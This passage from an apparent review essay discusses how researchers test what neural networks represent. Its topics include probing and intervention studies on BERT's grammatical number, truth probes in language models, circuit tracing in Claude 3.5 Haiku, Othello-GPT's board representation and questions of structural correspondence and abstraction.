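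A powerful probe causes a different problem, because it could work out the grammar itself. BERT's activations preserve nearly everything about the sentence, so the success of a probe with several layers would be weak evidence that BERT had encoded the grammar. Harding describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. BERT cannot have encoded the labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising them, and that kind of probe is too powerful to trust.

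In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT's activations for sentences from Wikipedia. The probes decoded the subject noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. The verb was hidden behind a blank marker that carries no number, but number became decodable there over the first seven layers, consistent with BERT moving the information from the noun to the verb. However, a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

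### Erasing and flipping number

To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the verb. If θ has length 1, the weighted sum of the activations, λ, measures how far an activation *h* lies in the plural direction. The intervention subtracts some multiple α of that amount:

$$h' = h - \alpha\lambda\theta$$

In an invented example, a layer has two units, θ is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation for "keys" is (5, 0), so λ is 3. With α = 1, the activation becomes (3.2, −2.4) and λ falls to 0, which erases the difference between singular and plural. With α = 2, it becomes (1.4, −4.8) and λ is −3, so a probe with *b* = 0 classifies it as singular with the same confidence as it classified the original as plural. The component of the activation perpendicular to θ stays the same in both cases.

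Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often detect grammatical number along another. Lasri and colleagues kept erasing directions until linear probes failed, which took between 17 and 70 directions from the noun's representation, depending on the layer. They then measured how much less often BERT preferred the correct verb form.

| Layer at which number is erased | Fall in accuracy when erased at the subject noun | Fall in accuracy when erased at the hidden verb |
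|---|---|---|
| 0 (input, before the first layer) | 32 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 28 points | 1 point |
| 6 | 22 points | 1 point |
| 8 | 4 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 0 points | 29 points |
| 12 | 0 points | 23 points |

Removing just as many random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at the input and at most 1 point at any later layer. The damage therefore comes from losing information about grammatical number, not simply from losing dozens of directions. The results also show that BERT relies on this information at the noun in the early layers and at the verb in the last few.

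The zeros at the noun are an example of idle information. In layers 10 and 12, probes can still decode the noun's number almost perfectly, but BERT no longer relies on it there. Someone who had only used probes would have reported a representation of number in the wrong place.

The zero effect at the verb in layer 8 probably has a different explanation. Number is readable there too, but after it is erased, BERT can still collect it from the rest of the sentence in later layers. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words. When an erasure changes nothing, the network may not use the information, it may have another copy, or the erasure may have been incomplete.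 Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes still read a property after this method has removed everything a linear probe can find.

Flipping the subject's number inside a network is more informative than erasing it, because a network that has lost the number should guess and get about half its verbs right, while one that reads the flipped value should get nearly all of them wrong. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this on BERT with sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT got 91.7% of the verbs correct before the intervention. After they flipped number at every position in layer 8, 84.6% were incorrect. Flipping it only at the subject in that layer left 57.5% correct. In sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows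 that the author is singular, and BERT spreads the information over several words.

These figures come from Hao and Linzen's strongest setting, with α = 5 along eight directions. In the invented example, that would take λ from 3 to −12, far beyond the mirror image at −3. BERT may never produce such activations by itself, and a network in an unfamiliar state can behave oddly for reasons unrelated to content. One sign of this is that unrelated outputs also get worse. Hao and Linzen therefore made the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted them as accurately as before. Changing these words along eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average. This is good evidence that the number directions affect little besides number. The evidence would be stronger if the random changes had moved the activations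 exactly as far, as Harding recommends. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

A change can also alter more than its target while staying within the normal range. Harding imagines BERT completing "The man with the children" with "waves". If erasing grammatical number also disrupted BERT's analysis of which words belong together, BERT would lose its preference for "waves" over "wave", and the researcher would wrongly attribute this to the loss of number. To guard against this, researchers can train probes for the other properties and check that their readings stay about the same.

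### Correcting the network's own errors

These experiments show that a state carries information about grammatical number and controls the verb. They don't test for misrepresentation, because a state that merely switched the verb's form would pass them too. Flipping the state produces wrong verbs, but only because the researchers inserted a wrong value. Evidence of misrepresentation has to come from correcting errors that the network makes without interference.

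Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, came close to this with an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained probes to read the main verb's number (singular or plural) from the model's activations. In the upper layer, the probes averaged about 90% accuracy on sentences where the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability, and 62% where it favored the wrong one. The gap was already present at the subject and widened after a noun of the opposite number. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes' accuracy then fell below 50%. If the information had been lost, accuracy should have been about 50%, so the lower figure suggests that the activations often encoded the wrong number.

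They then ran the model on a standard set of test sentences, paused it just after the subject, and adjusted its activations slightly to move the probe's output towards the correct grammatical number. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The adjustment made "suggests" clearly more probable and hardly changed the predictions for the words between subject and verb. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of about three sentences, since there were only 41. On 369 nonsense versions, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or about 18 sentences.

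This is evidence that the LSTM sometimes misrepresented number, but most of its errors remained after the correction. The correction may have been too small, or the fault may have been elsewhere. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found errors that seem to have come from elsewhere, in a network that supplies missing word endings in Basque. When the network chose the wrong ending, its state still largely contained the information needed for the right one. In such cases the network fails to use a correct value, so the error is not evidence of misrepresentation. Giulianelli and colleagues also reported averages over groups of sentences. A stricter test would follow each error separately, and count it as misrepresentation only if the probe read the wrong number and the correction fixed that verb.

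Yetman doubts that representation should depend on this test, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within one kind of task. Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so the same activations might represent grammatical number when a network chooses verbs but not when it does something else. This objection matters more for a general theory of representation than for explaining why a model wrote "is" after "keys", which is a question about one task.

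### Probes for truth

The same methods have been less successful with truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On a topic left out of training, the probes were right 69% to 97% of the time. They seemed able to detect in general whether the model treated a statement as true.

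The probes were less accurate on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% for scientific facts, depending on the layer, and from 72–77% to 43–56% for companies. Guessing would have given about 50%. Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training set, along with negated statements about the other topic, raised accuracy to only 53–60% for facts and 57–63% for companies.

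Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that accompanied truth in the training set. Judging by the probes' scores, this property was probably more complicated than a match between the words. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it should have scored about 18% on negated facts.

Later work argues that truth was there to be found, but that these probes had mixed it up with something else. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation for a statement as

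$$a = \mu + \tau t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction *t*<sub>G</sub> always points from false to true, while *t*<sub>P</sub> reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe that sees only affirmative statements learns the sum of the two directions. If *t*<sub>P</sub> is the longer one and they are at right angles, the probe will read negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement isolates *t*<sub>G</sub>. Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

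How well a single direction works also depends on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the failure on negations was due more to the model than to the probe. Among the Llama models it compared, the more capable ones had more consistent truth directions, particularly under negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts in layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every negated statement the wrong way round, but probes from the middle layers ranked them well. This does not obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last nine of LLaMA's 60 layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reported that in smaller models, the more facts a model cannot produce, the worse a single direction performs relative to a full linear probe.

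By 2026, failure on negation was no longer a general result about language models. *Social Priors* (2026) found one direction in Qwen3-32B that perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. But a model can still fail to use the truth of a statement even when it can be read from its activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as chatbots. Probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography, but OLMo 2's answers reflected this information only weakly, and Apertus's answers tended to be the wrong way round.

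In both base models, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements classified the negated statements backwards, as if it were tracking whether a city and a country belong together regardless of the "not". The models' answers may have followed this association and left the correct information unused, although nobody tested this for individual statements. After the models were further trained on sample conversations, the same kind of probe classified the negated statements correctly.

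### From single units to directions

All of these studies look for directions across many units rather than a single unit that stands for "plural" or "true". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that most units in a language model respond to several apparently unrelated things. This is probably because the model has more concepts to represent than units. It can fit them in by giving each concept a direction instead of its own unit. For instance, two units can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart. The concepts interfere when they occur together, but this does little harm if they rarely do. With thousands of units, a model has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles.

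A probe finds a direction only for a property that the researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they should mean. It is a small network that turns an activation *a* into a much longer list *z*, and then tries to rebuild *a* from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a + c_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2z + c_2$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in *z*:

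$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_i z_i$$

The penalty pushes most entries in *z* to zero for any input, so the autoencoder must reconstruct each activation from a few directions out of many. Each entry is an internal feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then test the name by changing the feature and observing the output.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews criticisms of this and related assumptions, including that each concept has only one representation and that it stays the same in every context. Even grammatical number does not fully fit these assumptions. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and verbs, and that erasing the noun directions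 at the verb does not hurt performance. In the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied, probes trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later because the network had begun to store number differently.

### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, gets from one internal feature to the next. A list of features does not show these steps. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, that reproduces what the model's units contribute to later layers instead of rebuilding an activation. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features had raised or lowered which others on the way to the answer.

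The graph describes the substitute model, which does not match Claude exactly, so it supplies only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested each hypothesis by changing the features in Claude itself. The method takes attention patterns as given and does not explain them. It gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. These cases show that Claude can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

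Claude correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It may have memorised a link between the two cities, and the graph did show such a shortcut. But the graph also showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain. Like flipping number in BERT, this experiment is not evidence of misrepresentation, because the researchers supplied the wrong state.

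Another case is rhyme. Claude generates one token at a time, so it could in principle write a line of verse and look for a rhyme only at the end. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line about hunger that ended "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the ending and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Claude does not always plan or the method misses some plans.

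A model's own account of how it works is a poor substitute for such experiments. To add 36 and 59, Claude combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude had learned how people explain addition from text, separately from learning to add.

In the third case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features tracked the language of the prompt, but the main steps used features that responded to "small" and to the idea of an opposite in all three languages. Of 27 features that they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, although only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features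 for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. However, the replacement features had to be six times as strong as in the prompt they came from, so, as with the strongest setting in BERT, Claude may have been in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many features Claude shares across languages, without changing any activations. They ran it on paragraphs about many subjects and on their translations, and counted the features each pair of texts had in common. In the middle layers, translations shared far more features than unrelated paragraphs did, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still has an advantage in Claude, because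 the shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages.

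## Checking whether internal states mirror the structure of their subject

The experiments on BERT and Claude mostly tracked one piece of information at a time, such as whether a grammatical subject is plural or which state a city is in. Researchers have also looked for structural correspondences, in which relations among a network's activations mirror relations among a set of things, as a map mirrors relations among places. The cases studied include a board game, colours and the streets of Manhattan.

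### Why a match proves little by itself

Structural correspondences are easy to find. If we pair ten activation patterns at random with ten cities, and call one pattern "higher" than another when its city is further north, the order of the patterns perfectly mirrors the order of the cities, even if the network has never processed anything about cities. The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem of this kind in 1928, in a discussion of Bertrand Russell's theory of perception.

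One remedy is to count only relations that affect the system's processing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone could pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that their order by colour matched some order among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the colours represent nothing.

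A relation between internal states can make a difference to what a system does and still match things that have nothing to do with the system. Williams imagines that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own activity patterns, but the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore also requires that the system's success at its task depend on how good the match is. Philosophers say that a system exploits a correspondence that meets both requirements.

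Place cells in a rat's brain are a likely example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected to each other. In several models of how animals plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before the animal moves. If those models are right, a rat whose connections matched the maze poorly would choose bad routes.

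### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-studied case in a network involves Othello, a game in which Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the position is hard to work out from a list of moves.

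Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on such lists. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

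They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Two-layer probes had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer of the version trained on random games, compared with 26.2% in the same layer of an untrained network. A two-layer probe might compute part of the position itself, but that would not explain why it did so much worse on the untrained network.

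*Emergent Linear Representations* explains why the linear probes failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT encodes whose disc is on a square, not what colour it is. Let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

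$$c = s \times t$$

No weighted sum of *s* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe cannot read *c* from them. But it can read *s* directly, and the network needs *s* rather than *c* because the rules are the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for this encoding works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations *x* in small steps until the probe read a different disc on one square:

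$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

*L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers otherwise used information about the old position. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have learned the right moves for those boards by memorizing how games continue.

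This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT exploits the correspondence. In games of random legal moves, the possible next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so tracking the board explains the network's success. And when one disc changes, the predicted moves change as the rules require. The evidence that the network mirrors the board's layout is weaker. Li and colleagues plotted the probe's weights for each square and found that the squares formed a rough grid, while those for an untrained network were more jumbled. But they did not test whether Othello-GPT relies on that grid.

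The result holds for more than one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Local rules and incoherent maps

Many researchers say that networks like Othello-GPT have a world model, meaning an internal model of whatever produces their data. Othello-GPT probably lacks what this phrase suggests, a compact set of rules like the ones a person learns. A 2024 investigation, cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), found that the network updates its board with many local rules. Under one rule, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the other player. This rule covers only part of one line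 on the board, and it can be wrong, since A4 may have trapped discs in another direction and left this line unchanged. The investigators could not rule out that the network also had a general method, but they thought it more likely that it had only local rules.

This finding is evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. It is still consistent with the network representing the board, because the local rules describe how the network works out the position. The probes and interventions show that it gets the position right almost every time and uses it.

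A network would have a more serious problem if it treated the same position differently depending on which moves led to it. Measuring how often its next move is legal can miss this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

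Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, and if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should allow it after that one and not the other. They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They also tested detours by replacing some of each transformer's turns with other legal ones and checking whether it still completed a valid route.

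| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Location read correctly by a probe | Compression score (0 to 1) | Distinction score (recall, 0 to 1) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random routes | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

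Without detours, all three networks gave valid routes at least 96% of the time. But the two trained on shortest routes had no coherent map. Their activations encoded the current location, yet the turns they allowed also depended on the route taken to get there. Even the network trained on random routes did not have an accurate map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street plan implied by its directions, they got streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They then added random errors to correct directions at the same rate and got a plan much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's mistakes were not just random errors added to an accurate map.

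The same tests gave opposite results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The championship version failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same position as equivalent, and it made illegal moves as soon as it faced detours. The random-game version did well on both tests and played near-perfect games despite detours. Vafa and colleagues' study is thus evidence against a coherent board in the championship version and for one in the random-game version, which received most of the attention. The random-game version was also trained on far more games, so the comparison cannot show whether the variety or the number of games made the difference.

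*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets an even stricter standard, calling a network sound only if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games is not sound, since about one in 10,000 of its predictions is illegal. Soundness is a reasonable standard for software that must never fail, but it is too strict for representation, which has to allow for error.

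### Colours, places and dates

Unlike Othello-GPT, which deals only with a game, language models produce text about things that exist outside text. Williams reviews several studies that found structural correspondences between such things and the models' internal states. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave three similar language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". They compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates so that colours that look alike are close together. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant.

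In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported a comparable result for places and dates in the language models Llama-2 and Pythia. Linear probes could recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the models' activations. Along certain directions, the activations for events were in chronological order.

These matches could be side effects of a match with patterns in text. People write about turquoise and teal in similar ways because the colours look alike, so a model that tracked only which words occur in similar contexts would also mirror the relations between colours, without representing colours. To tell whether a model represents colours or only patterns in text, we need to know which match it uses.

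There is some evidence that language models respond to relations between their activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when a model names the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a list of numbers to the activations, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". However, adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often made the right capital more likely but not the model's answer.

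Chen and colleagues (2023) changed how closely the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, matched real geography. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations, then moved the activations for a city closer to its true coordinates or further away. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer made the models slightly better. The decline alone would be weak evidence, because pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can do damage, but general damage would not explain the improvement.

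Williams sees two gaps in Chen and colleagues' argument. The first is that they did not compare the match with geography to a match with word statistics, which might have mattered more. The second is that true answers are the wrong measure of the models' success. Both models had learned only to predict text, so on Williams's view their success consists in predicting probable words. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would give a false answer but still correctly predict what people write.

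Williams argues that training on people's ratings, which most chatbots receive, can give a model the task of producing true answers, because raters reject false answers for being false. But raters can reject only what they believe to be false. If they had not heard about Kraków either, they would have rewarded "Warsaw". Ratings therefore connect a model to the facts only where raters know them, as they do for most capitals.

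Even a model trained only to predict text might exploit a match between its internal states and the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes an experiment to determine whether a given model exploits a match with the world or with word statistics. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a researcher could adjust the model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Until someone does this, the studies of colours, places and dates show that language models mirror parts of the world, but not that they represent those parts by mirroring them.

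### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also produce the right output even if its internal states don't mirror the structure of its subject. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes the position of a pixel as input and gives its colour as output, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Because there are so few possible inputs, researchers can also display each unit's activations as a picture and see how the network builds up the image.

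Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures with no set target. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made offspring by randomly changing the parents' networks. The pictures in one line of descent became symmetrical, later resembled a face, and eventually turned into a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual training method.

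The two pictures look the same, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while every such change in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

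Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, the symmetry of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because aspects that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent aspects separate.

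A simple function illustrates fracture. The graph of *y* = |*x*| is a symmetrical V, and a network could compute it in either of these ways:

$$y = k\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\bigr), \qquad y = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

If *k*, *a* and *b* are all 1, the two versions give identical outputs. But changing *k* changes the slope of both arms of the V, whereas changing *a* affects only the right arm. The symmetry is built into the first version, but the second has it only because *a* and *b* happen to be equal.

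Kumar and colleagues also looked for order in directions across many units, rather than in single units, and still found disorder in the trained network. One objection is that the comparison favours Picbreeder, because its users preferred pictures with interesting variations, while training on one fixed picture doesn't reward a network for producing a skull whose mouth can open. Kumar and colleagues largely accept this. They suspect that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent, because networks evolved towards a fixed picture also became bloated.

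### How far the result extends

Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may also have fractured and entangled representations, but the evidence is less direct. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese in all three. GPT-4 got both right. It may have acquired one general method of adding, or just enough separate methods to cover the cases. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. This could mean that it had separate procedures for the two tasks, but the word task was also harder, since replacing some words made others ungrammatical.

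Other evidence points towards unified representations. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features for "opposite" in English, French and Chinese. Gradient descent can also produce a single general rule. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon learned the training examples but failed on new ones for a long time, then suddenly got nearly all of them right, a phenomenon known as grokking. By then, its scores for the possible answers followed a simple pattern that depended on the sum of the two numbers.

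In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether unified factored representations help networks keep old abilities when they learn something new. They repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a picture or graph, then back on the original, and checked whether the rest of the picture or graph had stayed intact. Networks with unified factored representations forgot substantially less. The benefit depended on the new material, because training on a variation that was asymmetrical or too far from the original could destroy the symmetry.

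Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, looked for a way to produce such representations by gradient descent. They trained a second network to reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for making them easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular activations. The method also reduced the number of training steps a transformer needed to grok division modulo 97. In the fastest setting, the median reduction was about 12-fold compared with transformers that had only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the reduction could exceed 100-fold.

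Both results suggest that a network's internal organisation matters even when its outputs are correct. But they come from small networks on simple tasks, so they do not show how fractured the representations in large language models are. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote both papers and the original one by Kumar and colleagues.

### Whether a patchwork can represent

Freeborn argues that a patchwork can be a genuine model of its subject because it only has to preserve the relations that matter for a particular purpose. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learned the shape of a ring doughnut from values at separate points in space. It was given no explicit information about holes, but the many flat pieces it learned fitted together into a closed surface with exactly one hole.

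Othello-GPT's board is a representation by the standard of information, use and training history, even if hundreds of local rules produce it. Separately produced parts can form one representation as long as they are consistent with each other. If they are not, the network can only represent something narrower. The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes may represent individual intersections, since its activations carry information about the current location, though researchers would have to intervene on those activations to find out. It does not represent the street plan, because no single plan fits the directions it gives.

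The trained skull network is accurate at every pixel, but no state before the output mirrors the skull's symmetry, so there is little reason to say that the network represents the skull as symmetrical. Finding out whether a network represents a structure therefore requires examining its internal states, even when its output is accurate.

People's representations may be patchworks too. Freeborn suggests that a physicist catching a ball relies on many overlapping regularities rather than on Newton's laws, and would probably miss the ball on the moon. But according to Kumar and colleagues, people can deliberately reorganise their representations. Someone with two mental maps may suddenly realise that both show the same place, and combine them without any new information. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear equivalent of this in the language models of 2025.

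## Measuring how abstract the representations are

Abstraction means treating different cases as the same in the respect that matters and ignoring their other differences. A network that computes the two arms of a V with separate weights, for example, does not capture what the arms have in common. Critics have long judged neural networks to be poor at abstraction, but it is hard to say whether the critics are right because the word covers at least three abilities.

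Abstraction can mean tolerance of irrelevant variation, such as recognising a chair from the front, from behind and in poor light. It can also mean having concepts that apply across domains, as "opposite" applies to sizes, temperatures and political views. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* similarly describes abstract knowledge as capturing the essential structure of the world and carrying over to situations unlike the one in which a person learned it. Some people instead mean the ability to follow rules that work whatever their inputs are about. Anyone who accepts that all sparrows fly and that Abe is a sparrow can conclude that Abe flies, and the same step works for robins. A system can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a pocket calculator adds any two numbers by the same rule but can't recognise a badly written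 7.

### Tolerance of irrelevant variation

In 1690 John Locke asked how people who have only seen particular triangles acquire the general idea of a triangle. Particular triangles have incompatible properties, such as three equal sides or no equal sides, and Locke wrote that the general idea must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied that nobody can picture such a thing, and that children can talk about sugar-plums without first combining countless inconsistent properties. Berkeley and David Hume proposed that we reason with one particular triangle and let it stand for the others, ignoring its size and exact angles. But the mind then has to pick suitable examples and know what to ignore in them, an ability Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

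Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that convolutional networks show how a system can form general ideas. A network can represent the general idea of a triangle as a region in the space of its activations, rather than as a picture. All triangles end up close together in that region and away from squares, even though a triangle and a square of the same size and tilt may look more alike, pixel by pixel, than two different triangles do. Buckner calls the process transformational abstraction. Each stage transforms the input so that differences in size, position and angle, which engineers call nuisance variation, matter less. By Buckner's definition, one format is more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation that a system must overcome to succeed at those tasks.

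The network makes its representations more abstract through convolution, rectification and max-pooling. Rectification turns negative results into zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns a row of seven pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, into six values. Pooling keeps the largest of the first three and the largest of the last three.

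| Row of pixels | After the filter | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 −1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 −1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 −1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |

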